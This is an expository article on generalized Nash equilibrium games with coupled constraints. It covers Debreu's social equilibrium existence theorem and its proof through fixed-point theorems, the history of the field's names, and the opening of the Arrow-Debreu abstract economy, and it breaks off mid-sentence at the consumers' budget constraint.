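# Generalized Nash equilibrium: games with coupled constraints, the existence of equilibria and the complexity of finding them

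## Games in which one player's choice limits another's

In a generalized game, the strategies open to each player depend on what the other players choose. In the usual models of game theory, players affect each other's payoffs but not each other's options. For example, a driver can keep to the left or to the right whatever the oncoming traffic does, though the consequences will differ. A supermarket shopper, however, can buy only what her pay and the shop's prices permit, and she sets neither. Dasgupta and Maskin (2015), in *Debreu's social equilibrium existence theorem*, use these two cases to explain why the usual model is too narrow for economics. A generalized Nash equilibrium is a profile of strategies in which each player's strategy is allowed given what the others do, and no other allowed strategy would be better for that player.

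Debreu (1952), in *A Social Equilibrium Existence Theorem*, proved that such equilibria exist under certain conditions. Arrow and Debreu (1954), in *Existence of an Equilibrium for a Competitive Economy*, used this result to prove that a competitive economy has an equilibrium. Facchinei and Kanzow (2007), in *Generalized Nash Equilibrium Problems*, report that for about four decades almost only economists and game theorists used the model. Engineers and operations researchers began using it in the 1990s, and now apply it to telephone lines, energy markets and pollution limits.

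### Definitions

Number the players 1 to $n$. Player $i$ picks a strategy $x_i$ from a strategy set $X_i$, which may be an interval of numbers, a list of quantities to buy, or whatever else the application calls for. A profile $x = (x_1, \dots, x_n)$ holds one strategy for each player, and $x_{-i}$ stands for the strategies of everyone except player $i$. The payoff $u_i(x)$ is the number that player $i$ wants to make as large as possible. (Operations researchers mostly write costs and minimize them. Only the sign changes.)

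All of that describes an ordinary game. A generalized game has one more ingredient for each player: a correspondence $A_i$, meaning a rule that assigns a set, not a single point, to each input. The set $A_i(x_{-i}) \subseteq X_i$ contains the strategies allowed to player $i$ when the others play $x_{-i}$. Call it the feasible response set. A profile $x^*$ is a generalized Nash equilibrium if, for every player $i$,

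$$x_i^* \in A_i(x_{-i}^*) \quad \text{and} \quad u_i(x_i^*, x_{-i}^*) \ge u_i(x_i, x_{-i}^*) \ \text{ for all } x_i \in A_i(x_{-i}^*).$$

Apart from notation, this is Debreu's definition. The other players' choices stay fixed while player $i$ considers a change, and it does not matter whether the change would violate another player's constraints.

Nash equilibrium is the special case in which $A_i(x_{-i}) = X_i$ for every $x_{-i}$. The first condition then holds automatically, and the second is the usual requirement that no player gains by changing strategy alone. Arrow and Debreu explained this reduction. In their generalization, one agent's choice "affects both the pay-off and the domain of actions of other agents".

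Constraints alone can rule out an equilibrium, whatever the players' payoffs. Blagojević and Schütte (2025), in *Topology of the Generalized Nash Equilibrium Problem*, impose two minimal requirements: each player must always have at least one feasible response, and at least one profile must be allowed for all players at once. The first requirement does not imply the second. Suppose two players each choose 0 or 1, and player 1 must copy player 2 while player 2 must differ from player 1. Each player always has exactly one allowed strategy, but no profile satisfies both constraints.

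One can replace the sets $A_i$ with a penalty by giving a player a payoff of minus infinity whenever she breaks her constraint. As long as every feasible response set is nonempty, the ordinary Nash equilibria of this penalized game are exactly the generalized equilibria of the original. But the payoffs are now discontinuous at the edge of the allowed region, so the standard existence theorems for ordinary games, which assume continuous payoffs, do not apply.

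### Shared and player-specific constraints

Under a shared constraint, one set $C$ of allowed joint profiles binds all players alike. Two flats on one internet line of capacity 1 are an everyday case: their usage must satisfy $x_1 + x_2 \le 1$, and the limit is the same inequality for both. In general

$$A_i(x_{-i}) = \{x_i : (x_i, x_{-i}) \in C\}.$$

*NashOpt* (Bemporad, 2026), which describes software for computing these equilibria, gives the examples of traffic on common roads and wireless systems that share bandwidth. Blagojević and Schütte give the example of gas companies whose combined production must not push a pipe past its rated pressure. If $C$ is convex, meaning that it contains the straight segment between any two of its points, the shared constraint is called jointly convex. Facchinei and Kanzow single out this class because its theory is much more complete than that of the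 general case.

A player-specific constraint binds one player and need not bind the others. The shopper's budget is an example. Her employer's wage offer and the shop's prices determine which baskets she can afford, but neither the employer nor the shop has to keep her spending within her budget. Arrow and Debreu needed a generalized game because a consumer's budget depends on prices and incomes that other agents determine.

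Some limits involve only a player's own strategy, such as the number of hours in her day. Pang (2019), in *Four Lectures on Generalized Nash Equilibrium Problems in Finite Dimensions*, calls these private constraints to distinguish them from coupled ones. They can be included in $X_i$ and need no new theory.

### An example with one equilibrium

Let two players each choose a number in $[0,1]$, and let each player's payoff equal her own number. Without further limits both would play 1. Now add a player-specific constraint for each of them:

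$$\text{player 1: } x_1 \le 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}x_2, \qquad \text{player 2: } x_2 \le 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}x_1.$$

So $A_1(x_2) = [0,\, 1 - x_2/2]$, and likewise for player 2. Neither player's payoff depends on the other's choice, so the players affect each other only through the constraints.

More is always better, so each player's best allowed strategy is the upper end of her interval. In equilibrium, then, $x_1 = 1 - x_2/2$ and $x_2 = 1 - x_1/2$. Putting the second equation into the first gives

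$$x_1 = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 - \tfrac{1}{2}x_1\right) = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{4}x_1,$$

hence $x_1 = 2/3$, and then $x_2 = 2/3$ as well. No other profile solves both equations, so $(2/3, 2/3)$ is the only generalized Nash equilibrium.

Other profiles fail for different reasons. At $(1,1)$, the equilibrium of the unconstrained game, each player exceeds a ceiling of $1/2$. The profile $(1/2, 1/2)$ is allowed, but either player could rise to $3/4$. At $(1/2, 3/4)$, player 2 is exactly at her ceiling, but player 1 can still rise to $5/8$. This would lower player 2's ceiling to $11/16$ and leave her above it, but player 1's move is still allowed because it breaks only player 2's constraint. So $(1/2, 3/4)$ is not an equilibrium.

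Suppose instead that both players must satisfy both inequalities. At $(1/2, 3/4)$ player 1 can no longer increase $x_1$, since that would violate $x_2 \le 1 - x_1/2$, and player 2 cannot increase $x_2$ either. This profile is now an equilibrium, as is every other point on the bent line from $(1,0)$ through $(2/3, 2/3)$ to $(0,1)$. Changing only which player must satisfy which inequality has turned a single equilibrium into infinitely many.

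### Fixed points, and the conditions behind them

Let $B_i(x_{-i})$ be the set of player $i$'s best allowed strategies against $x_{-i}$, and let $B(x)$ be the set of profiles that combine one such strategy for each player. A profile $x$ is a generalized Nash equilibrium exactly when every player is playing a best allowed response, which means that $x \in B(x)$, or that $x$ is a fixed point of $B$. In the example, $B(x_1, x_2)$ contains only the profile $(1 - x_2/2,\ 1 - x_1/2)$, and the only fixed point is $(2/3, 2/3)$. To prove that a game has an equilibrium, one looks for conditions under which $B$ must have a fixed point.

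Proofs that an equilibrium exists rely mainly on two fixed-point theorems, one published by L. E. J. Brouwer in 1911 and the other by Shizuo Kakutani in 1941. Brouwer's theorem states that every continuous function from a nonempty, compact (closed and bounded), convex set in Euclidean space to itself has a fixed point. On the interval $[0,1]$, the graph of such a function is an unbroken curve from the left side of the unit square to the right side, so it must meet the diagonal, where output equals input. Brouwer's theorem applies to the example because each player always has exactly one best response, and it varies continuously.

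Often a player is indifferent between several strategies, and then $B$ is a correspondence, which Kakutani's theorem can handle. Let $S$ be a nonempty, compact, convex set in Euclidean space, and let $\varphi$ assign to each point of $S$ a nonempty, convex subset of $S$. If $\varphi$ has a closed graph, then some $x$ in $S$ satisfies $x \in \varphi(x)$. Debreu (1975) traced the theorem to a lemma that John von Neumann proved in 1937 for a model of economic growth. The standard way to use either theorem is to treat each player's choice as a separate optimization problem and obtain the equilibrium as a fixed point of all of them together (Filos-Ratsikas, Hansen and colleagues, 2024, *PPAD-membership for Problems with Exact Rational Solutions*).

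Without convex values, a fixed point may not exist. Take $S = [0,1]$, and let $\varphi(x)$ be $\{1\}$ for $x < 1/2$ and $\{0\}$ for $x > 1/2$. If $\varphi(1/2) = \{0,1\}$, the graph jumps across the diagonal and there is no fixed point. Convexity requires $\varphi(1/2)$ to include the whole interval between 0 and 1, so a vertical segment joins the two pieces of the graph and crosses the diagonal at $1/2$.

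Contractibility, a weaker property than convexity, is sometimes enough. A set is contractible if one can shrink it continuously to one of its points without leaving the set. Formally, Debreu requires a continuous function $H(t, z)$, with $t$ running from 0 to 1 and all values inside the set $Z$, such that $H(0,z) = z$ and $H(1,z) = z^0$ for every $z$ in $Z$. Every nonempty convex set is contractible, since each point can slide along a straight line to $z^0$. A crescent is contractible but not convex, and a ring is neither because it has a hole.

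Such shapes do occur as sets of best responses. In an example from Blagojević and Schütte, a player picks a point in the plane, and the player's loss is the smaller of the horizontal and vertical distances to the rival's point. The loss is zero at every point directly above, below or beside the rival's, so the best responses form a cross. The cross is not convex, but it is contractible because it can be shrunk continuously along its arms to the centre. Debreu's existence theorem requires sets of best responses to be contractible but not necessarily convex.

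The remaining two conditions concern how a feasible response set changes as the other players move. The graph of $A_i$ is the set of all pairs $(x_{-i}, x_i)$ in which $x_i$ is allowed against $x_{-i}$. It is closed if every limit of allowed pairs is also allowed. For player 1 in the example, the graph is the part of the unit square on and below a sloping line. With the strict inequality $x_1 < 1 - x_2/2$, the graph would exclude the line, and player 1 could have no best strategy because $x_1$ could always move closer to the upper limit without reaching it.

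A closed graph is not enough, because options can still vanish suddenly. In a modified version of the example, player 1 may use all of $[0,1]$ when $x_2 \le 1/2$, but only $[0, 1/2]$ when $x_2 > 1/2$. This graph is closed, but strategy 1 is available at $x_2 = 1/2$ and no strategy near it is available when $x_2$ is just above $1/2$. Player 1's best response is 1 when $x_2 \le 1/2$ and $1/2$ when $x_2 > 1/2$. The graph of best responses is therefore not closed, because its points with $x_2 > 1/2$ converge to $(1/2, 1/2)$ as $x_2$ falls to $1/2$, where $1/2$ is no longer a best response. Kakutani's theorem then does not apply to $B$.

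Lower semicontinuity excludes this. It requires that for every option $y \in A_i(x_{-i})$ and every sequence $x_{-i}^k$ that converges to $x_{-i}$, there are options $y^k \in A_i(x_{-i}^k)$ that converge to $y$. The closed graph is still needed. If player 1 can choose from $[0,1]$ when $x_2 < 1/2$ and from $[0,1/2]$ when $x_2 \geq 1/2$, lower semicontinuity holds but the graph is not closed, and the best response again jumps. The two rules for player 1 differ only at $x_2 = 1/2$.

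Debreu's 1952 terminology differs from modern usage. He calls a correspondence "semicontinuous" when its graph is closed, and "continuous" when it is what authors now call lower semicontinuous. Modern papers often use upper semicontinuity where this report uses a closed graph. The two properties are equivalent for correspondences with closed values inside one compact set.

### The names

The term "social equilibrium" comes from Debreu's 1952 paper, which uses it only in the title. In the text, Debreu writes of "social systems" and of an "equilibrium point", the term John Nash had used for ordinary games in 1950. Online reference works credit Debreu with calling the model a "generalized N-person game", but that phrase does not appear in the paper. He later used "social equilibrium" loosely, and in the 1975 survey he applied it even to the problem that Nash's theorem solves. Arrow and Debreu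 introduced the name "abstract economy" for the model in 1954.

The discussion of coupled constraints grew out of a 1965 paper by J. Ben Rosen. *The generalized Nash game proposed by Rosen* (Calderón, 2023) describes his game as one in which a shared constraint couples the players' strategy sets. Since then, some authors have used "coupled-constraint equilibrium" to mean any generalized Nash equilibrium, and others to mean only Rosen's case. Facchinei and Kanzow observe that people have often mistaken his case for the whole subject.

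The term "pseudo-game" was originally a criticism. Facchinei and Kanzow quote a 1983 book in which Tatsuro Ichiishi insisted that an abstract economy is not a game, because players cannot know their own feasible sets before they know the others' strategies. The term has since become neutral. *Fisher Markets with Social Influence* (2023), for example, defines an ordinary game as a pseudo-game with constant correspondences.

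The present name seems to come from operations research. Harker (1991) used it in the title *Generalized Nash games and quasi-variational inequalities*, and the abstract lists "social equilibria" and "pseudo-Nash games" as alternatives. No earlier title in Pang's chronology contains the words, so the name probably dates from 1991. The mathematics in Harker's title is older. Pang and Fukushima (2005) credit Alain Bensoussan with having seen by 1974 that these games lead to quasi-variational inequalities, equilibrium conditions in which the set of allowed deviations depends on the solution.

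By 2007 "generalized Nash equilibrium problem" was the most popular name among operations researchers. Facchinei and Kanzow, who adopted it, also list pseudo-game, social equilibrium problem, equilibrium programming, coupled constraint equilibrium problem and abstract economy. They attribute the variety to researchers working in many fields, some of whom did not know of each other's results. *Rethinking Arrow–Debreu* (2025) calls the model a "generalized game", taking its definition from Kreps (2012), and calls the solution simply a Nash equilibrium, as do Blagojević and Schütte. A reader therefore cannot tell from the term "Nash equilibrium" alone whether the strategy sets are fixed.

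## Debreu's social equilibrium theorem and its proof

Debreu worked out his theorem at the Cowles Commission for Research in Economics in Chicago, then the centre of mathematical economics. He had trained as a mathematician in Paris. According to Düppe (2012), in *Arrow and Debreu De-Homogenized*, he cared less about games than about using the most general fixed-point theorem that topologists could offer. Two mathematicians in Chicago, Saunders Mac Lane and André Weil, helped him with one that Samuel Eilenberg and Deane Montgomery had published in 1946. He wrote a discussion paper on saddle points and another on economic equilibrium, and in the summer of 1952 he combined them into the eight pages of *A Social Equilibrium Existence Theorem*. (Düppe dates the first discussion paper to January 1951, Debreu's own footnote to November 1951.)

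### The theorem

For each player $i$, let $\varphi_i(x_{-i})$ be the best payoff she can attain when the others play $x_{-i}$:

$$\varphi_i(x_{-i}) = \max_{x_i \in A_i(x_{-i})} u_i(x_i, x_{-i}).$$

Her set of best responses $B_i(x_{-i})$ contains the strategies in $A_i(x_{-i})$ that attain this maximum. Debreu proved that a generalized Nash equilibrium exists if, for every player $i$,

1. the strategy set $X_i$ is a contractible polyhedron;
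2. $A_i(x_{-i})$ is nonempty for every $x_{-i}$, and the graph of $A_i$ is closed;
3. the payoff $u_i$ is continuous on the graph of $A_i$;
4. the best attainable payoff $\varphi_i$ is continuous;
5. the set of best responses $B_i(x_{-i})$ is contractible for every $x_{-i}$.

A convex cell is the set of all weighted averages of finitely many points, such as a triangle or a cube. A polyhedron here is any set that one can bend and stretch, without tearing or gluing, into a finite union of convex cells. A disc is a polyhedron because one can deform it into a square. Crescents and all nonempty compact convex sets in Euclidean space are also polyhedra. All polyhedra are compact, so a continuous payoff attains its maximum on the closed set $A_i(x_{-i})$, and $\varphi_i$ is well defined.

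None of the five conditions requires convexity. The payoff needs to be defined only where player $i$'s strategy is allowed, and Debreu lets it take the values $+\infty$ and $-\infty$. The theorem still does not cover the penalized game, in which forbidden strategies earn $-\infty$, because its payoffs are discontinuous.

The game with the single equilibrium $(2/3, 2/3)$ satisfies all five conditions. Each player chooses from an interval and has a single best response. Both players' best attainable payoffs are continuous, and player 1's is $\varphi_1(x_2) = 1 - x_2/2$.

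### The fixed-point theorem behind it

Debreu needed a fixed-point theorem for correspondences whose values need not be convex, so he used the following special case of the Eilenberg–Montgomery theorem. Let $Z$ be a contractible polyhedron, and let $F$ assign to each point of $Z$ a contractible subset of $Z$. If $F$ has a closed graph, then some $z$ in $Z$ satisfies $z \in F(z)$. Kakutani's theorem has the same form, with "convex" in place of "contractible" for both the domain and the values.

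Eilenberg and Montgomery assumed only that the values are acyclic, which means, roughly, that they have no holes that homology can detect. Contractible sets are acyclic. According to McLennan (2006), in *Fixed Point Theorems*, economic theory loses little by assuming contractible values instead.

McLennan also gives the ingredients of a later, more elementary argument for the contractible case. It begins with ordinary continuous functions $f$ from $Z$ to itself. The Lefschetz fixed-point theorem of 1923 assigns each such function an integer that does not change under continuous deformation. The integer is 1 for a constant function and 0 for a function without fixed points. Since $Z$ is contractible, a deformation $H(t,z)$ shrinks $Z$ to a point $z^0$, and $f(H(t,z))$ deforms $f$ into the constant function with value $f(z^0)$. So the integer of $f$ is 1, and $f$ has a fixed point.

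The fixed-point theorem for functions extends to correspondences by approximation. Mas-Colell and McLennan showed that for every $k$ there is a continuous function $f_k$ whose graph lies within distance $1/k$ of the graph of $F$. Each $f_k$ has a fixed point $z^k$, and by compactness some subsequence converges to a point $z$. Each pair $(z^k, z^k)$ lies within $1/k$ of the graph of $F$. Since that graph is closed, it contains $(z,z)$, so $z \in F(z)$.

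Blagojević and Schütte use a form of the Eilenberg–Montgomery theorem that gives conditions under which two functions on the same space must agree at some point. They apply it to the graph of $F$, with one function sending each pair $(z, z')$ to $z$ and the other sending it to $z'$. When the conditions hold, the functions agree at some pair, so $z = z'$ and $z$ is a fixed point of $F$.

Compactness and contractibility of $Z$ are not enough to guarantee a fixed point. Topologists had conjectured that they were, but Kinoshita (1953), in *On some contractible continua without fixed point property*, constructed a compact contractible set in three-dimensional space and a continuous function from the set to itself without a fixed point. Such a set cannot be a polyhedron. A footnote in Debreu's paper, published a year earlier, already gives the right generalization. It replaces the polyhedron with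 a compact set that is both contractible and locally contractible, which means roughly that small pieces around each point can also be shrunk to a point.

### The proof

Let $X = X_1 \times \dots \times X_n$ be the set of all profiles, and let

$$B(x) = B_1(x_{-1}) \times \dots \times B_n(x_{-n}).$$

The proof consists in checking that the fixed-point theorem applies to $B$ on $X$.

By condition 1, each $X_i$ is a contractible polyhedron, and so is their product, the domain $X$. It is a polyhedron because the product of two convex cells is a convex cell. It is contractible because, if each $H_i$ shrinks $X_i$ to a point, then $H(t,x) = (H_1(t,x_1), \dots, H_n(t,x_n))$ shrinks $X$ to a point. The same argument, applied to the sets of best responses, shows that $B(x)$ is contractible for every $x$ when condition 5 holds.

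It remains to show that the graph of $B$ is closed. Take profiles $x^k$ that converge to $x$, and profiles $y^k \in B(x^k)$ that converge to $y$. The claim is that $y \in B(x)$. For each player $i$, the strategy $y_i^k$ is allowed against $x_{-i}^k$, so by condition 2 the limit $y_i$ is allowed against $x_{-i}$. Since $y_i^k$ is also a best response,

$$u_i(y_i^k, x_{-i}^k) = \varphi_i(x_{-i}^k).$$

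As $k \to \infty$, the left side converges to $u_i(y_i, x_{-i})$ by condition 3, and the right side converges to $\varphi_i(x_{-i})$ by condition 4. The two limits are equal, so $y_i$ attains the best payoff available against $x_{-i}$. This holds for every player, so $y \in B(x)$.

The fixed-point theorem gives a profile $x^* \in B(x^*)$. Every player's strategy in $x^*$ is a best allowed response to the other players' strategies, so $x^*$ is a generalized Nash equilibrium.

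The proof does not assume that some profile satisfies all the players' constraints at once. The existence of such a profile is part of the conclusion. No such profile exists in the game where two players each choose 0 or 1, player 1 must match player 2, and player 2 must differ from player 1. Only the first condition fails in this game, because $\{0,1\}$ consists of two separate points and cannot be shrunk continuously to a single point within itself. Suppose instead that both players choose from all of $[0,1]$, player 1 must play $x_2$, and player 2 must play $1 - x_1$. These rules agree with the old ones on the values 0 and 1, but now $(1/2, 1/2)$ satisfies both constraints.

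### When the best attainable payoff is continuous

Condition 4 is awkward because it concerns the solution of an optimization problem, not the data of the game. Debreu concedes that it is "not well adapted to applications", because it restricts $u_i$ and $A_i$ jointly. He therefore adds a Remark that $\varphi_i$ is continuous if $u_i$ is continuous and $A_i$ is lower semicontinuous with a compact graph. A closed graph is compact when the strategy sets are compact.

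The proof has two parts. We drop the subscript $i$, write $p$ for the other players' profile, and let $p^k$ be any sequence converging to $p$.

The upper half shows that the best payoff cannot jump up as $p^k$ approaches $p$: for every $\varepsilon > 0$, $\varphi(p^k) < \varphi(p) + \varepsilon$ once $k$ is large. Suppose this failed for infinitely many $k$. For each of them choose a best response $y^k \in A(p^k)$, so that $u(y^k, p^k) = \varphi(p^k)$. By compactness, some subsequence of these $y^k$ converges to a strategy $y$, and because the graph is closed, $y \in A(p)$. Along the subsequence,

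$$\varphi(p^k) = u(y^k, p^k) \to u(y, p) \le \varphi(p),$$

which contradicts the assumption that $\varphi(p^k)$ stays at least $\varepsilon$ above $\varphi(p)$. Lower semicontinuity has played no part so far.

The lower half shows that the best payoff cannot fall suddenly either. Choose a best response $y$ at the limit, so that $y \in A(p)$ and $u(y,p) = \varphi(p)$. Lower semicontinuity provides strategies $y^k \in A(p^k)$ that converge to $y$. They need not be best responses, but the best payoff is at least as high as what they earn:

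$$\varphi(p^k) \ge u(y^k, p^k) \to u(y,p) = \varphi(p).$$

So for every $\varepsilon > 0$, $\varphi(p^k) > \varphi(p) - \varepsilon$ once $k$ is large. Together the two halves give continuity.

Either half can fail while the other holds, as with the earlier rules that cut player 1's options from $[0,1]$ to $[0,1/2]$. If the cut applies only above $x_2 = 1/2$, her best payoff drops from 1 at that point to $1/2$ just above it, so the lower half fails. If the cut already applies at $x_2 = 1/2$, her best payoff is $1/2$ at that point but 1 just below it, so the upper half fails.

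The Remark's condition is sufficient for condition 4 but not necessary. Suppose player 1's options still vanish just above $x_2 = 1/2$, but she now prefers small numbers and has payoff $-x_1$. Her best response and best payoff are then always 0, so $\varphi_1$ is continuous although $A_1$ is not lower semicontinuous. In this respect Debreu's theorem is broader than the main theorem of Blagojević and Schütte, which weakens the topological conditions but requires lower semicontinuity.

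Debreu's five conditions are also not necessary for an equilibrium to exist, although *The Computational Complexity of Variational Inequalities and Applications in Game Theory* (2024) calls them necessary. Suppose again that player 1 prefers large numbers and loses the options above $1/2$ when $x_2 > 1/2$. Player 2 also prefers large numbers and keeps her old limit $x_2 \le 1 - x_1/2$. Condition 4 fails for player 1, yet $(1/2, 3/4)$ and $(1, 1/2)$ are both equilibria.

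Most readers now meet the Remark as part of the maximum theorem of Claude Berge, who published it in a 1959 book on topology. Berge assumes a continuous objective and a correspondence with nonempty compact values that is both upper and lower semicontinuous. He concludes that the maximum is continuous and that the set of maximizers is upper semicontinuous. Wilkins (2018), in *Fixed Point Theorems and Economic Equilibria*, finds the same two halves in Berge's proof, one bounding the maximum from above and one from below. Berge then obtains the maximizers by intersecting the feasible set with a correspondence that has a closed graph, much as Debreu picked out the part of the graph of $A_i$ where $u_i$ equals $\varphi_i$. So Debreu had the substance of both conclusions seven years earlier, but for subsets of Euclidean space, while Berge's theorem covers far more general spaces.

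Debreu restated the result in his 1959 book, *Theory of Value*, and referred readers to Berge for the general theory. He also told them not to try to prove that the maximum is continuous.

### The version with convex sets

The theorem that textbooks and papers now usually quote replaces contractibility with convexity throughout. It requires a payoff that is quasiconcave in the player's own strategy, which means that a mixture of two strategies is never worse than the worse of the two:

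$$u_i(\lambda y_i + (1-\lambda) z_i,\, x_{-i}) \ge \min\{u_i(y_i, x_{-i}),\, u_i(z_i, x_{-i})\} \quad \text{for } 0 \le \lambda \le 1.$$

Suppose that for every player $i$, the strategy set $X_i$ is a nonempty, compact, convex subset of Euclidean space, $u_i$ is continuous and quasiconcave in $x_i$, and $A_i$ is lower semicontinuous with a closed graph and nonempty convex values. Then a generalized Nash equilibrium exists.

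By the Remark, $\varphi_i$ is continuous, so the earlier limit argument shows that $B$ has a closed graph. It remains to show that the best responses to $x_{-i}$ form a convex set. Let $y_i$ and $z_i$ be two of them. Any point between them lies in $A_i(x_{-i})$, because that set is convex, and its payoff is at least $\varphi_i(x_{-i})$ by quasiconcavity. No allowed strategy has a payoff above $\varphi_i(x_{-i})$, so this point is also a best response. Kakutani's theorem then gives a fixed point of $B$ without algebraic topology.

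Dasgupta and Maskin prove, without using $\varphi_i$, that the best-response correspondence has a closed graph. Suppose a limit of best responses were not a best response. Then some allowed strategy would be strictly better in the limit. By lower semicontinuity, there would be allowed strategies close to it far enough along the sequence, and by continuity these would beat the supposed best responses, a contradiction.

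Authors disagree about whom to credit for this version. Dasgupta and Maskin attribute it to Debreu's 1952 paper, while *Rethinking Arrow--Debreu* credits both that paper and Kreps. Blagojević and Schütte take it from Ichiishi's 1983 book, and *Inverse maximum theorems and some consequences* (2022) credits Arrow and Debreu. It follows immediately from Debreu's theorem, since compact convex sets are contractible polyhedra, but Debreu did not state it in the 1952 paper.

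### What the convex version leaves out

The convex version does not cover a player whose best responses form a cross. Suppose two players each pick a point in the unit square, and neither player's choice restricts the other's options. Player 1 picks $(a,b)$ and player 2 picks $(c,d)$. As in the example from Blagojević and Schütte, player 1's loss is the smaller of the two distances $|a-c|$ and $|b-d|$, so her best responses are all the points with $a = c$ or $b = d$. Her payoff is not quasiconcave. Against $(1/2, 1/2)$, her loss is zero at both $(1/2, 0)$ and $(0, 1/2)$, but $1/4$ at the point halfway between them. Player 2 wants to be as close as possible to the point opposite player 1's, $(1-a, 1-b)$.

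Debreu's theorem applies to this game because a cross is contractible and both players' best attainable payoffs are constant, whereas Kakutani's theorem does not apply to the game's best responses. One can also find the equilibria by hand. When player 1 plays $(a,b)$, player 2 plays $(1-a, 1-b)$, and $(a,b)$ is a best response to this exactly when $a = 1/2$ or $b = 1/2$. In equilibrium, player 1 can therefore be anywhere on the cross through the centre of the square, with player 2 at the opposite point.

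The feasible response sets can be non-convex as well. Suppose a plant can run at up to a quarter of its capacity or at three quarters and more, but at nothing in between, and that a rival's activity $x_2$ lowers its upper limit slightly:

$$A_1(x_2) = [0, \tfrac14] \cup [\tfrac34,\, 1 - \tfrac18 x_2].$$

If the owner always prefers more output, her best response is the single number $1 - x_2/8$, which varies continuously with $x_2$. Debreu's conditions therefore hold for her even though her options form two separate pieces.

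Economists have seldom needed this freedom. McLennan (1988), in *Selected Topics in the Theory of Fixed Points*, reports "some applications" of the Eilenberg–Montgomery theorem in economics, but many of the fixed-point theorems for convex sets. His 2006 survey names only two papers in which contractible but non-convex values occur. One reason is probably that a modeller can often check that a payoff function is quasiconcave before solving anything, whereas to check that every set of best responses is contractible, she must already know a good deal about the solutions.

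The topological theorem has recently proved useful for a different kind of non-convexity. Jordan and Kamgarpour (2025), in *Nash Equilibria in Games with Playerwise Concave Coupling Constraints*, study shared constraints under which the set of allowed profiles is not convex and may consist of several disconnected pieces. They show that each piece is contractible and look for a fixed point inside one. However, they quote the fixed-point theorem for all compact contractible sets, and Kinoshita's example shows that this version is false. Their argument also needs the pieces to be locally contractible or to have a similar property.

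### Nash's theorem and saddle points

Nash's theorem concerns finite games, in which each player has a finite list of actions and may randomize over them. Player $i$'s strategy set $X_i$ is the set of probability distributions over her actions, which is compact and convex. Her expected payoff is continuous in all the probabilities and linear in her own, hence quasiconcave in her own strategy. The other players' strategies do not restrict her choice, so $A_i(x_{-i}) = X_i$ for every $x_{-i}$, and this constant correspondence has a closed graph and is lower semicontinuous. The convex version therefore applies, and the equilibrium it provides is a Nash equilibrium in randomized strategies.

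For a saddle point, let two players choose $x \in X$ and $y \in Y$, and let player 1 receive $f(x,y)$ and player 2 receive $-f(x,y)$. At an equilibrium $(x^0, y^0)$ neither can gain by a change, so

$$\min_y f(x^0, y) = f(x^0, y^0) = \max_x f(x, y^0).$$

This is the definition of a saddle point. Debreu's corollary states that one exists if $X$ and $Y$ are contractible polyhedra, $f$ is continuous, and the set of maximizers over $X$ for each $y$ and the set of minimizers over $Y$ for each $x$ are contractible. It includes as a special case von Neumann's 1928 theorem, which assumes that $f$ is quasiconcave in $x$ and quasiconvex in $y$ (that is, $-f$ is quasiconcave in $y$).

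The minimax equality follows in one line. If $(x^0, y^0)$ is a saddle point, then

$$\max_x \min_y f(x,y) \ge \min_y f(x^0,y) = \max_x f(x,y^0) \ge \min_y \max_x f(x,y).$$

The opposite inequality, $\max_x \min_y f \le \min_y \max_x f$, holds whenever both values exist, because a player does at least as well moving second as moving first. So the two values are equal, and the highest payoff player 1 can guarantee herself is also the lowest payoff player 2 can hold her to.

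*Inverse maximum theorems and some consequences* proves the reverse implication, deriving the convex version for generalized games from the corresponding theorem for ordinary games. Berge's theorem shows that best responses form a correspondence with a closed graph and nonempty, compact, convex values. A converse of Berge's theorem then gives new continuous, quasiconcave payoffs whose maximizers over the whole strategy set are exactly those best responses. The ordinary game with these payoffs therefore has the same equilibria as the generalized game.

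In the $(2/3, 2/3)$ example, one can write the new payoffs down directly:

$$v_1(x) = -\left(x_1 - 1 + \tfrac12 x_2\right)^2, \qquad v_2(x) = -\left(x_2 - 1 + \tfrac12 x_1\right)^2.$$

With these payoffs both players can choose anything in $[0,1]$, and $(2/3, 2/3)$ is again the only equilibrium. When a player has several best responses, the squared distance to the nearest one may be discontinuous, which is why the converse theorem is needed. If the convex version's conditions hold, then, coupled constraints add nothing to the existence question. But constructing the new payoffs requires knowing every player's best responses, so the reduction does not by itself make an equilibrium easier to find.

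### Which part mattered

Debreu and his readers valued different parts of the paper. In March 1952 he told Arrow that the Princeton mathematician Albert Tucker thought replacing convexity with contractibility contributed enough to mathematics to deserve publication in a mathematical journal. Arrow agreed that Debreu should publish the generalization separately, but preferred Kakutani's theorem for their joint paper. He wrote that economists were just getting used to Kakutani's theorem and that yet another fixed-point theorem might not help them. Düppe quotes both letters.

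Dasgupta and Maskin call the 1952 article a "landmark paper" because Debreu extended the notion of a game, found conditions under which an equilibrium exists, and gave Arrow and himself the key tool for their work on markets. They regard his conditions on strategy sets and payoffs as a straightforward generalization of Nash, and say the proof is new in its use of lower semicontinuity. In Debreu's text that argument appears only in the Remark after the theorem. Dasgupta and Maskin do not mention contractibility, which Debreu and Tucker had thought the main advance. Debreu also moved away from it, using Kakutani's theorem in *Theory of Value*. In his 1975 survey he called Kakutani's theorem the most powerful tool for existence proofs in economics.

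## From social equilibrium to market equilibrium: the abstract economy of Arrow and Debreu

Economists most wanted an existence proof for markets. In 1874 Léon Walras described an economy as a system of simultaneous equations in which supply equals demand for every good but, as Arrow and Debreu point out, he gave no conclusive argument that the equations have a solution. Abraham Wald proved existence in the 1930s under narrow assumptions. In his model of production, every process uses its inputs in fixed proportions and demand behaves as if there were only one consumer. Arrow and Debreu needed neither assumption. They described the economy as a generalized game, showed that the game's equilibria are exactly the economy's competitive equilibria, and used Debreu's 1952 theorem to prove that an equilibrium exists.

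### The economy as a game

The model has finitely many commodities. The same good at another place or date counts as a separate commodity, so the model also covers investment. A price vector $p$ lists one price per commodity, and $p \cdot x$ is the cost of the bundle $x$ at those prices.

Consumer $i$ chooses a bundle $x_i$ from a set $X_i$ and receives utility $u_i(x_i)$. The labour she supplies counts as negative consumption. She starts with a stock $\omega_i$ of commodities and owns a share $\theta_{ij}$ of each firm $j$. Firm $j$ chooses a production plan $y_j$ from a set $Y_j$, with outputs positive and inputs negative, and its payoff is its profit $p \cdot y_j$.

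Arrow and Debreu add one fictitious player, the "market participant", who chooses the prices. Only relative prices matter, so this player can choose from the set $\Delta$ of price vectors whose components are nonnegative and add up to 1. The payoff is $p \cdot z$, the value of excess demand, where

$$z = \sum_i x_i - \sum_j y_j - \sum_i \omega_i$$

is what consumers take minus what firms produce and what consumers already own.

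Firms and the market participant have fixed strategy sets. Only the consumers face a coupled constraint, which is their budget:

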